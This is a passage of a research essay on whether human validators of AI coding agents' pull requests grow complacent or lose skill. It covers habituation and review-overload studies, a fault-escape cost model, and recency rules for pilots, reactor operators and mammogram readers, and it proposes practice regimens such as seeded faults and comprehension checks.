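Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of this in public code reviews. They used pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex had submitted to fairly popular open-source projects over about seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and put each person's reviews (11,429 in total) in chronological order.

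| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Most of the remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. Among reviews that gave a verdict, approvals rose from about 71 percent to 88 percent. The rise was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Fifty-two percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so and 20 percent stayed the same.

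If reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, their approval rate would have risen for people's pull requests as well as agents'. Yu and colleagues checked this using 11,415 reviews of pull requests by human authors in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of people's. By June, the rate had risen for agents but fallen to 29.1 percent for people, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents.

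But this compares whole groups month by month, because only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods to compare each with their own earlier reviews. The work may also have changed. If developers gave the routine jobs to agents and kept the difficult ones, agents' pull requests would get easier to approve and people's harder, even if reviewers read them just as carefully. Yu and colleagues found that the typical agent pull request didn't get smaller, but a change of the same size can be much easier to check.

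The main gap is that nobody measured the quality of the code. If the agents were making fewer mistakes by July, reviewers were right to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but think reflexive habituation fits better than justified trust, for two reasons:

- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and improvements in the agents should have shown up by date. However, the typical person in the study had only 17 reviews, and everyone's experience grew as the months passed, so it is hard to separate the two.
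- The people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). Yu and colleagues argue that people who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting as closely. But a comment often records a problem that the reviewer found. Someone who reads every line of a sound change and finds nothing wrong will approve it and write little.

Both patterns could also arise if reviewers get better at assigning work to agents. In many projects, the person who reviews an agent's work may also have given it the task. With experience, she learns which tasks the agent does well and how to describe them, so she gets better code to review. Her approvals would then rise with her own experience, but only for agents' work, even if she checked as carefully as ever.

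The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. The study shows that people reviewed agents' work differently as they gained experience with it, but researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers let through to show that they became complacent.

### Twice as much to review

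Reviewers may also skim because they have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

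The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

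These shares hide how much reviewing people did in total. Applied to the growth in volume, they give roughly the following picture for every 100 pull requests before the increase:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

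So people at this company wrote comments on more pull requests than before, but couldn't keep up with the volume. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and gave about twice as many silent approvals. This looks more like a limit on how much careful reviewing a person can do than like growing trust in AI. (A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, of course. The reviewer may have read everything and had nothing to add.)

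Reviewers also weren't more lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were just as likely to get a human review as the others. They got about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to decision. Part of the decline in human review came from company policy rather than complacency, because late in the period the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

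The company doesn't seem to have suffered much so far. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, such as a double charge that happens only when the payment processor is slow. He and colleagues chose a company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

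Open-source projects give a mixed picture:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or work on it. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use got a human review. The rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. A small number of very active contributors therefore seem to account for it.
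- According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI.
- In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers said they had more pull requests to deal with, and 26 percent called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

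### When it makes sense to look less

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes from an agent. If 10 percent are faulty and reviewers catch 80 percent of the faults, 20 faulty changes get through. The team then reviews another 1,000 changes from a better agent, and only 1 percent are faulty. If the reviewers relax and catch only half of the faults, 5 faulty changes get through, so customers are still better off even though the reviewers have become much worse at finding faults.

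In general, the number of faults that escape is

E = N × f × (1 − c)

where N is the number of changes, f is the share that are faulty and c is the share of faults that reviewers catch. The gain from a better agent disappears if the team uses it to produce much more code:

| Changes | Faulty | Caught | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 2 |
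| 5,000 | 1% | 50% | 25 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 80% | 10 |

With five times as many changes, 25 of the new agent's faults get past validators. That is more than with the old agent, even though the new one makes a tenth as many mistakes per change.

Whether the reviewers were wrong to relax depends on how much time they saved for each extra fault they missed. If a careful review takes 30 minutes and a quick one takes 10, quick reviews save 333 hours over 1,000 changes. With the new agent, they let three more faults through (five instead of two), so they save 111 hours per additional fault. With the old agent, the same drop in the share of faults caught, from 80 to 50 percent, would have let 30 more through and saved only 11 hours for each. So it makes sense to review the new agent's work quickly if a typical escaped fault takes less than 111 hours of work to put right, and the old agent's only if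 it takes less than 11.

Few faults are close to average in severity, though. A misaligned button costs almost nothing, while a double charge could cost far more in refunds and lost customers than 111 hours are worth. A sensible reviewer would therefore spend less time on buttons and more on payments. She would also slow down again if the agent got worse or started work on a part of the system it had never touched. If she skims everything regardless of the stakes, she is complacent, even if her average effort is about right.

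Having more changes to review doesn't affect this calculation for any single change, but it leaves the reviewer less time for each one. Carefully reviewing 1,000 changes takes 500 hours, or 30 minutes each. If the team still has only 500 hours when there are 5,000 changes, each one gets six minutes. A reviewer may know that payment code deserves longer but not have the time. The company can fix this only by hiring more reviewers, merging fewer changes or deciding which changes can skip human review.

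Reviewers also have trouble knowing how reliable the agent is, because they mostly learn about the faults they catch. If 1 percent of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches half of the faults, she sees five in 1,000 changes and may conclude that the agent's error rate is 0.5 percent. If she then relaxes further and catches only a quarter, she sees two or three and may think the agent has improved. Her trust can keep growing while the agent stays the same. Customer complaints should eventually correct this, but they may arrive months later and go to somebody else. An outside check on her catch rate, such as seeded faults (covered in a later section), would be more reliable.

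Reviewers could catch a smaller share of faults as an AI agent improves, even if they read as carefully as before. A better agent may no longer make the obvious mistakes, so the faults that remain could be harder to find. A fall in the catch rate from 80 percent to 50 percent, for example, wouldn't prove that reviewers were paying less attention. If harder faults were the cause, reviewers would need more skill or familiarity, and telling them to concentrate would achieve little.

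### Why coding practice may not fix inattention

Having reviewers write more code could help if they miss faults because their skills have faded, but the evidence on attention gives little reason to expect it to help with complacency. The radiologists were experts, yet in the clinic they missed cancers that they could see in a special session. The people in the flight simulation needed fewer competing tasks rather than more practice at spotting malfunctions. An engineer who writes payment code every Friday will be better able to recognise a misplaced key, but she will still miss it if she doesn't read the line it is on.

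Practice could still help indirectly. Oertel's participants found faults much faster in code they had written than in code they had never seen, and a reviewer who needs less effort to understand a change may be less tempted to skip it. If she works closely with an agent, she would also see some of its mistakes before anyone has corrected them and get a better idea of how often it fails. These are reasonable guesses, but none of these studies tested whether people who code more stay more attentive when they review.

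Coding practice also takes time, and complacency is worst when people are busy. An engineer who has ten hours a week to review 100 changes can spend six minutes on each. If she uses two of those hours to practice coding, she has less than five minutes per change. The practice would have to improve her reviewing enough to make up for the lost time, and it probably wouldn't if her problem was inattention.

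Managers can test whether reviewers miss faults because they lack skill or because they lack time and attention, and the test costs less than sending everyone on a course. They can mix a few changes whose faults reviewers missed with sound ones, give the mix to similar reviewers with plenty of time, and tell them that about half are faulty. If the reviewers now find most of the faults, they already had the ability, and the company should look at their workload before their coding. If they still miss the faults, more time and attention won't be enough.

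## How much recent practice do other professions require?

Some regulators require licence holders to have done a certain amount of recent practice, even if their skills show no signs of fading. Anyone who falls short of this recency requirement must stop doing the job, or part of it, until they have caught up. A software company could similarly require its validators to write or debug some code every month. The existing rules suggest several ways to define practice, but give much less guidance on how much to require.

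### What counts as practice

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for pilots in *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, for nuclear reactor operators in *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses*, and for people who take or read mammograms (breast X-rays) in *§ 900.12 Quality standards*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules for its own air traffic controllers in *Air Traffic Familiarization/Currency Requirements*. The regulations below are as they stood in July and August 2026.

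| Who | Minimum | What counts | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots carrying passengers | 3 take-offs and 3 landings in 90 days | Handling the controls alone, in the same kind of aircraft or an approved simulator | Can make up the landings by day without passengers |
| Pilots flying by instruments | 6 instrument approaches, plus holding and tracking courses, in 6 months | Doing these tasks in an aircraft or simulator | Must pass a proficiency check if the lapse exceeds 6 months |
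| Reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Actively doing the operator's job | 40 hours of shift work under direction, including a full plant tour |
| Doctors who read mammograms | 960 examinations in 24 months | Reading, including images that other doctors also read | Up to 240 readings under direct supervision |
| Technologists who take mammograms | 200 examinations in 24 months | Performing the examination | 25 examinations under direct supervision |
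| FAA air traffic controllers | 16 hours a month, with at least 1 at each position | Working the position | Must recertify |

The passenger rule sets no standard for the quality of landings, so a pilot who makes three poor ones still meets it. Airline pilots have a similar rule, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which also requires three take-offs and landings in 90 days. A pilot can meet the airline rule without navigating by radio beacon, the task that the pilots in Casner's study found hardest.

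The reactor rule counts time on the job, regardless of what happens during the shift. An operator can spend all her shifts watching a stable plant and keep her licence active without handling an emergency. She must also complete a separate requalification programme, but the shifts themselves probably do more to keep her familiar with the plant than to prepare her for an emergency. Her licence covers only that facility, and the plant tour required after a lapse makes sense for someone whose knowledge of the plant is out of date.

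Air traffic controllers can't count time spent instructing a trainee or checking a colleague's skills toward their required practice, even though both involve watching the work closely. Their supervisors must spend at least eight hours a month directing traffic themselves, and time in charge of the control room doesn't count. Under the same principle, a software company wouldn't count time spent approving an agent's changes as coding practice.

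Mammography sets separate requirements for the people who take the images and the doctors who read them. A doctor can stay qualified her whole career without operating the X-ray machine, as long as she reads enough images and keeps up her training. Hers is the only job in the table where judging other people's work meets the practice requirement.

### Where the numbers come from

Similar jobs can have very different minimums, and none of these texts gives a reason for its number. The FAA sets a monthly minimum for its own controllers, while the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 65.50 Currency requirements* lets someone with a tower operator certificate work if she has served in three of the past six months. Mammogram readers in the United States must average at least 480 examinations a year. Australia requires at least 2,000, according to *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics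 to predict their performances*, and England requires 5,000.

The tenfold difference between countries suggests that regulators don't know how many mammograms a doctor must read to stay competent. Some of the difference may come from how countries organise screening, but much of it is probably convention. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed its mammography rules in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms.

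Reactor operators must work 56 to 60 hours a quarter and air traffic controllers 16 hours a month, both about a tenth of a full-time job. That is a weak basis for a company to set aside half a day a week for coding, because a shift in a control room has little in common with an afternoon of debugging, and the two rules may agree only by coincidence.

A minimum can also ensure that there are enough cases to judge someone's performance. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a doctor has to read 2,770 screening mammograms a year before anyone can be 95 percent confident that she is doing an adequate job. The number is high because cancer is rare. At a typical rate of about four detected cancers per thousand women, 480 readings would yield about two, and a doctor who found only one might just have been unlucky. Judging someone who reviews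 50 agent-written changes a month is hard for the same reason if very few of the changes are faulty.

### Does reading more make people more accurate?

Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read?* (2011) describes the largest American study of this question at the time. Diana Buist and her colleagues studied 120 radiologists who had read 783,965 screening mammograms, and compared how many each radiologist read in one year with how well they did the next. They looked mainly at sensitivity, the share of cancers a radiologist catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of healthy women a radiologist calls back for more tests.

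On average, the radiologists caught 85.2 percent of cancers and called back 9.1 percent of healthy women, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*. Those who read more mammograms had fewer false alarms, with the best results at 1,500 to 4,000 a year. The researchers had expected them to catch a larger share of cancers, but found no clear increase.

They also simulated what higher minimums would do if 34 million American women had screening:

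| New minimum per year | Fewer women called back | Additional cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mammograms of any kind | 43,629 | 40 |
| 1,500 mammograms of any kind | 92,838 | 761 |
| 1,000 screening mammograms | 71,110 | 415 |
| 1,500 screening mammograms | 117,187 | 361 |

These effects are small. The radiologists called back 22.3 women for every cancer they found. At that rate, they would call back about 3.2 million women in the simulation, so even the largest reduction is less than 4 percent. The institute announced that the higher screening minimums wouldn't hinder detection, and didn't mention the missed cancers that Health Imaging reports. Higher minimums might also work by driving out radiologists who read few mammograms rather than by making anyone better, and Buist's team worried that this would leave too few radiologists to read them.

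The mix of radiologists' work mattered more than the amount. Some mammograms are routine screening, and others are diagnostic, done to investigate a symptom or a suspicious earlier image. Radiologists who did at least 90 percent screening called back 5.6 percent of healthy women and found 3.4 cancers per thousand. Those who did less than 80 percent screening called back 10.7 percent and found 4.8 cancers per thousand. Buist concludes in her slides *US and International Variation in Volume and Performance Measures* that volume explains little of the difference between radiologists.

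Other studies disagree about whether people who read more mammograms catch a larger share of cancers. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics* cites eight studies that found no link, five that found they do, and one that found a more complicated pattern. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* describes Norwegian research in which readers did best at 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year and caught fewer cancers above that, possibly because they were tired or rushed.

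The most relevant comparison for someone who has stopped practising is between radiologists who routinely read mammograms and those who don't. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, the two groups caught similar shares of cancers, but those without routine practice raised more false alarms. If code review works the same way, an out-of-practice validator might still find the double charge but also send back a lot of sound code. That would be annoying and expensive, though less dangerous than approving faulty code. The study compared different people, so it can't show how one person's accuracy changes after they stop practising.

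### Following up one's own decisions

Diagnostic work might help because it lets radiologists find out whether their suspicions were right. *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (Buist, Anderson and Smith, 2014) tested this with 96 of the radiologists, counting how often each one read the follow-up images of women that radiologist had called back.

| Own cases followed up per year | Cancers caught | Healthy women called back | Women called back per cancer found |
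|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 81.1% | 6.7% | 17.4 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 24.6 |

Radiologists who followed up more of the women they had called back themselves had significantly higher sensitivity (p = 0.039). Sensitivity was not significantly associated with the total number of women they followed up, including those called back by other radiologists (p = 0.15). Buist and colleagues take these results as support for the idea that direct feedback improves screening.

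But a radiologist can catch more cancers simply by calling back more women. A standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart, whatever her threshold for raising an alarm, is

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the radiologists who followed up few of their own cases, d′ is 0.88 + 1.50, or 2.38. For those who followed up many, it is 1.13 + 1.26, or 2.39. On these averages, both groups could tell cancer from healthy tissue equally well, and the second group was just quicker to raise an alarm. (This is a rough calculation, because the measure assumes two bell curves of equal width and the averages don't adjust for differences between patients.)

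The radiologists who followed up more of their own cases were also more likely to have specialist training and read more mammograms overall, so feedback may not have caused the change in threshold. In the study of routine and non-routine readers, by contrast, radiologists who got feedback on the women they called back raised fewer false alarms. Feedback may well help, but these studies don't agree on how.

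A reviewer who investigates her own suspicions about payment code, and sometimes finds a real double charge, may start to question more changes. For code with such high stakes, this lower threshold is useful even if she is no better at telling good code from bad.

### Advice on flying by hand

Since 2013, the FAA has also encouraged airlines to promote manual flying "when appropriate" (*Manual Flight Operations*, 2013). AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reports that the agency had found an increase in manual handling errors in flight data and warned that pilots who use automation continuously might become less able to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong. The FAA wanted airlines to include manual flying in both training and normal flights. NBAA (2013), a business aviation association, reports that the advice was to switch off the autopilot when the workload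 is low.

*Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the FAA repeated the advice in 2017, adding that crews should weigh possible threats and errors when deciding when to fly by hand. The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flying together with managing and monitoring automation. *AC 120-123*, a passage that a pilot posted on a forum, encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand "at least periodically", but doesn't specify how often. The equivalent from EASA, the European regulator, is *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which isn't mandatory either.

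A recommendation for the FAA on manual flying cites Casner's study for the claim that cognitive skills such as navigation and recognising failures "erode quickly if not practiced". But that study tested its pilots only once, so it can't show how quickly such skills erode.

Software engineers could easily adopt the idea of practising when the workload is low. An engineer could fix a minor bug in the payment system by hand on a quiet day, with a colleague nearby, so that her first manual fix there isn't during an outage. Easy repairs may not prepare her for hard ones, though, so she would probably need harder exercises too.

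### Is a validator more like a pilot or a mammogram reader?

On most days, a validator's work is similar to reading mammograms. She examines something she didn't make, usually finds nothing wrong, and decides whether it needs another look. If the comparison held completely, she could stay competent by reading enough code changes, without writing any code.

But radiologists mainly need to know what cancer looks like, and running the X-ray machine would teach them little about that. Validators need to know how programs go wrong, which people learn partly by building and repairing them. So the rules that let doctors read mammograms without taking any are weak evidence that engineers can judge code without writing any. Radiologists can also apply their knowledge of breasts to new patients, while a validator who moves to a new code base may have to learn details specific to it, such as why it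 has a background job for unpaid orders.

Mammography clinics must also compare each reader's decisions with later diagnoses and tell her the results at least once a year. If a clinic learns that a woman it examined has breast cancer, it must review her earlier images. A company could likewise trace every serious software fault to the review in which it was missed and show the validator her mistake. Without such feedback, a validator could meet a quota of 960 reviews while repeating the same mistake.

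A validator is more like a pilot if she has to take over when the agent fails. Suppose the shop starts charging customers twice and the agent's repairs keep making the problem worse. If she has to find the cause and fix it herself, she needs recent practice at debugging and changing the payment system, as well as reading its code.

Even then, unlike a pilot, she can usually wait until Monday to look for the cause, because the shop can switch off automatic retries or go back to last week's version. That won't refund the customers, and some faults damage data in ways that going back doesn't repair. Landings also resemble one another far more than bugs do, so an airline can learn more about a pilot from three recent landings than a company could learn about an engineer from three recent repairs.

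So a company would have to decide who takes over from the agent before it could write a sensible recency requirement. An engineer who is on call for payments should do some of her practice on real payment code. A colleague who only approves or rejects changes, and can call on that engineer when something breaks, might need only a minimum number of careful reviews with feedback, although nobody has tested this for software.

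## Which kinds of contact with code keep a validator competent?

If a company required its validators to spend three hours a week working on code, it would still have to decide what they should do in that time. Writing a feature, chasing a bug and explaining a change to a colleague exercise different abilities. Researchers have tested some of these activities on developers and others on plant operators or doctors, while several are mainly advice from practitioners. (The costs in this table are rough judgements.)

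| Activity | Mainly exercises | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing selected parts by hand | Skill, and familiarity with those parts | Hours of slower work | Experiments on how well developers understand their own code |
| Debugging without AI | Skill and familiarity | Anything from minutes to days | An experiment on developers learning a library; practice in other fields |
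| Making small changes | Familiarity | Up to an hour each | Observation of students working on existing code |
| Predicting what code will do, then running it | Skill and familiarity | Minutes | Advice; mental rehearsal in other fields |
| Explaining a change aloud | Familiarity, and attention if she expects to have to do it | Minutes for two people | Advice; memory experiments |
| Answering questions about a change | Familiarity, and attention if she expects the questions | Minutes, plus writing the questions | Advice; knowledge tests in a simulated plant |
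| Reviewing seeded faults | Attention, and skill if she gets feedback | Preparing the faults and keeping them out of the product | A way to measure developers; a precedent in baggage screening |
| Rotating reviewers | Familiarity across the team | Slower reviews at first | Advice |

### Doing a task or rehearsing it

Several of these activities are low-effort substitutes for real work on the code. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, tested such substitutes on 240 engineering students who learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The basic procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve and waiting until a tank held 200 litres. In one experiment, the order was always the same. In another, the last steps depended on a temperature reading, and in a third, people had to run a second procedure at the same time.

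A week after the training, a quarter of the students got no refresher. The others spent about 30 minutes on one of these:

- Practice, in which they started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- A skill test, in which they had a single attempt and heard that a town's water supply depended on it.
- Rehearsal, in which they did exercises about the procedure without running the plant, such as putting steps in order and finding errors in a written sequence.

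Everyone then started the plant again without help, a week or two later (the paper gives both intervals). These are the average shares of all possible mistakes that people made on that attempt:

| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps depend on a reading | Two procedures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

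Across the three experiments, people who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than the skill test (p = 0.001). But the practice group had four attempts and a manual, so the amount of practice may explain its advantage. Rehearsal matched the skill test on mistakes, but when the right steps depended on a reading, people who had rehearsed produced less than a litre of purified gas on average, compared with 160 litres after the skill test and 106 after practice.

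*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports a similar split in two earlier experiments with 68 people each. People who practised or demonstrated the start-up kept their skill. Those who rehearsed it or answered questions about it kept their knowledge of the procedure but lost some of their ability to carry it out.

This is a good reason for engineers who have to repair the payment system when an agent can't to practise repairs instead of only talking about them. It gives a validator who only approves changes much less reason to write code. She looks for errors in something another person or an agent produced, which is closer to the rehearsal exercises than to running the plant. Coding practice would have to make her better at finding those errors, and Frank and Kluge didn't test whether running the plant makes people better at finding errors in a written procedure.

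These students were also beginners who went only weeks without practice. *Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation* covers a longer period and tests trainee doctors who had learned to resuscitate newborns. Those who had a refresher after three months retained more at six months, whether they used a realistic simulation or a game on a screen. If code is similar, an engineer could practise on a copy of the payment system with an old bug put back in, without waiting for a real failure.

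### Going back to look at the code

Validators already read code every day, but how they read may matter. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) describes the small Copilot study mentioned earlier, in which fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar sports web application of 3,818 lines. They worked for up to 30 minutes without Copilot and then up to 30 minutes with it. They passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 48 percent with Copilot and 52 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little, so the order may have hidden some loss of understanding.

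The researchers then compared the eight students who understood the code best after using Copilot with the other seven. The first group went straight from adding code (including accepting Copilot's suggestions) to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the second group. Qiao and colleagues call this a verification loop, but it doesn't include running tests. The 4.7-fold difference is partly due to the first group switching between activities more often in general. After adding code, they looked at code next about 41 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. They also spent 8 percent of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the others spent 24 percent.

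Better programmers may be more inclined to check, so the study can't show that checking improves understanding. Qiao and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis. A validator could try checking by opening an agent's change in her editor, altering a line, looking at what other code uses it, and altering it again. This takes longer than scrolling through the change on a web page, but much less time than writing it from scratch.

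### Explaining, answering and predicting

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly practitioners' articles, on how developers lose their understanding of AI-assisted software and try to keep or regain it. Many of the sources recommend a comprehension gate, which requires developers to show they understand a change before they merge it. One recommends that at least one person fully understand every AI-written change before it goes live. Another describes setting up an agent to quiz the developer and block the change until she can explain it. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, similarly told IT Brew that developers should have an "oral defense" of why they accepted what AI produced.

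The review collects advice but doesn't test it. Tavantzis and colleagues don't say how common each practice is, because their sources aren't a representative sample. The 76 sources may also be less independent than their number suggests, since publication peaked the month after Storey, who co-wrote the review, popularised the term "cognitive debt" in a blog post, although the researchers excluded sources that only restated her argument.

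Some indirect evidence supports comprehension gates. In the memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, people who used an external aid lost almost nothing if they knew a memory test was coming. A validator who expects a colleague to question her may therefore read more carefully, and the colleague might not need to ask about every change. But Kluge and Frank's results suggest that answering questions maintains knowledge better than it maintains the ability to do the work. A validator could learn to explain the retry code very well and still struggle to repair it.

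Predicting what code will do requires more of the validator. Before a test that cuts the connection to the payment processor, she writes down how many charges she expects, then counts them afterward. If she expected one and sees two, either the code is wrong or she has misunderstood it, and she has to find out which. Qiao and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which students, before asking the AI, predict which files and functions need to change.

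Research on mental practice gives this some support. *Retrieval practice protects memory against acute stress*, a commentary, cites a meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues in which imagining a task helped more when the task required more mental operations, especially for beginners. This is encouraging because working with code is almost all mental operations. However, Frank and Kluge's rehearsal group did worst at producing gas when the steps depended on a reading. Running the code after each prediction should help, because it gives her the feedback that mental practice lacks.

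In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it. This is some evidence against the advice of one source in the review, which recommends that developers type out the code an agent suggests to build understanding "through muscle memory".

### Learning how the parts connect

A reviewer has to know that the background job is connected to the checkout to find that it charges customers again. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri et al., 2026) tested whether a map of the program helps developers understand such connections. Each box on the map describes what one part of the software does and lights up when an agent changes that part. Arrows show how the parts affect one another. Sixteen developers used an agent to make three successive changes to an existing program, Python-Markdown. Half had the map beside the chat, and the rest had only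 the chat.

Everyone passed all the tests for all three changes. They had time to look through the code and could consult the project while answering questions about it. Even so, the median score on the features they had just asked the agent to build was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without. An AI model marked the answers without an independent check by a person, and the questions may have been hard. Passing the tests and having the code available weren't enough to give these developers a thorough understanding of it.

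The map may have changed what they learned, though. Its users scored 7.5 out of 18 on relationships between parts, compared with 4.0 for the others, but only 0.5 out of 5 on where things were in the code, compared with 2.0. With eight people in each group, both differences could be chance. If they are real, the map helps a validator, because she can find the retry loop by searching for its name but can't search for a background job she has never heard of. The clearest difference was in speed. People without the map typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later changes than on the first, while map users kept roughly the same pace.

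Rotating reviewers could spread this knowledge across a team. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend rotating both reviewers and responsibility for parts of the code. One suggests checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each of the files that change most. But people who know a part of the system well tend to review it better, so a newcomer will probably miss more at first. Pairing her with the usual reviewer on payment changes would reduce that risk, but it would take up a second person's time.

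### Planting faults on purpose

Airport security has a precedent for seeded faults called threat image projection, in which X-ray machines can insert fake images of weapons or explosives into pictures of real bags. Screeners see threats more often, find out straight away whether they caught each fake, and have their detection rate measured. Reviewers of agents' code usually lack all three. Feedback during initial training also helped people learn and retain complex skills, according to research described in Ruhr University Bochum (2022).

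The precedent shows that an employer can test people during normal work, but not that the method would work for code. Oertel and colleagues put faults into developers' code to measure the developers' understanding, not to train them. Most of these faults changed existing code. A reviewer who trained on them might become quick at spotting swapped symbols and still miss a case that nobody wrote any code for. Real faults that the company's agents produced and its reviewers missed would be better training material.

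Someone would have to choose those faults, adapt them to current code and make sure they never reach customers, for example by automatically blocking any merge that contains one. Scoring an individual reliably would also take a long time. With one seeded fault a week, a validator would see 13 in three months. If she caught nine, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 87 percent. A company would learn more by pooling a whole team's results. One of Tavantzis's sources says that individual comprehension scores should not be tracked at all, and the researchers worry that using them to judge developers would discourage people from admitting what they don't understand.

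### The riskiest tenth

Some people recommend writing the riskiest tenth of the code by hand and leaving the rest to agents, but none of the experiments described so far tested that share or any other. The closest advice in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues comes from a source that recommends particularly strong human ownership of authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations, without specifying how much of that code to write by hand.

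How much work "a tenth" involves also depends on how much code the agents produce. At Anthropic, where the typical engineer's daily output has grown eightfold since 2024, a tenth of that output would be 80 percent of what an engineer used to write by hand, and she would still have to review the other nine tenths. At a company where output had only doubled, a tenth would be 20 percent of what she used to write.

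The rule's two aims can also conflict. Writing risky code may be good practice, but customers suffer when an out-of-practice engineer makes mistakes in it, and her retry code could be worse than the agent's. Teams don't always know which code is risky, either, and the background job probably looked harmless to whoever approved it.

She could instead sketch her own solution to a small payment change before opening the agent's version, then compare the two. One of the practitioner sources gives similar advice. This takes more work than reviewing alone, but gives her practice and feedback without requiring the company to use her code. If she creates the payment key before the loop and the agent creates it inside the loop, she will probably notice the difference.

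### One validator's week

The plan below is an untested illustration, and the times are guesses. It is for an engineer who approves agents' changes to the shop's payment system and is on call when the system breaks.

| Activity | Time | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix one bug in the payment code without AI, or an old bug in a copy of it | 90 min | Frank and Kluge's students made the fewest mistakes after practice. Shen and Tamkin's AI users met fewer errors and did worst on debugging questions. |
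| Write her own version of one small change before opening the agent's | 45 min | Oertel's participants checked code they had written faster than code they had prompted. The comparison with the agent's version is only advice. |
| Predict what three risky changes will do, then run them | 30 min | Mental practice helps with some tasks, but worked poorly in one of Frank and Kluge's experiments. |
| Explain one approved change to a colleague, who asks what could go wrong | 20 min | This is practitioners' advice, with indirect support from experiments in which people expected a memory test. |
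| Review one seeded fault among her normal changes and go over the result | 15 min | Baggage screening offers a precedent, and people miss fewer faults when faults are less rare. |
| Review a change to another part of the system with its usual reviewer | 20 min | This is practitioners' advice. Research on code review links familiarity with better reviews. |

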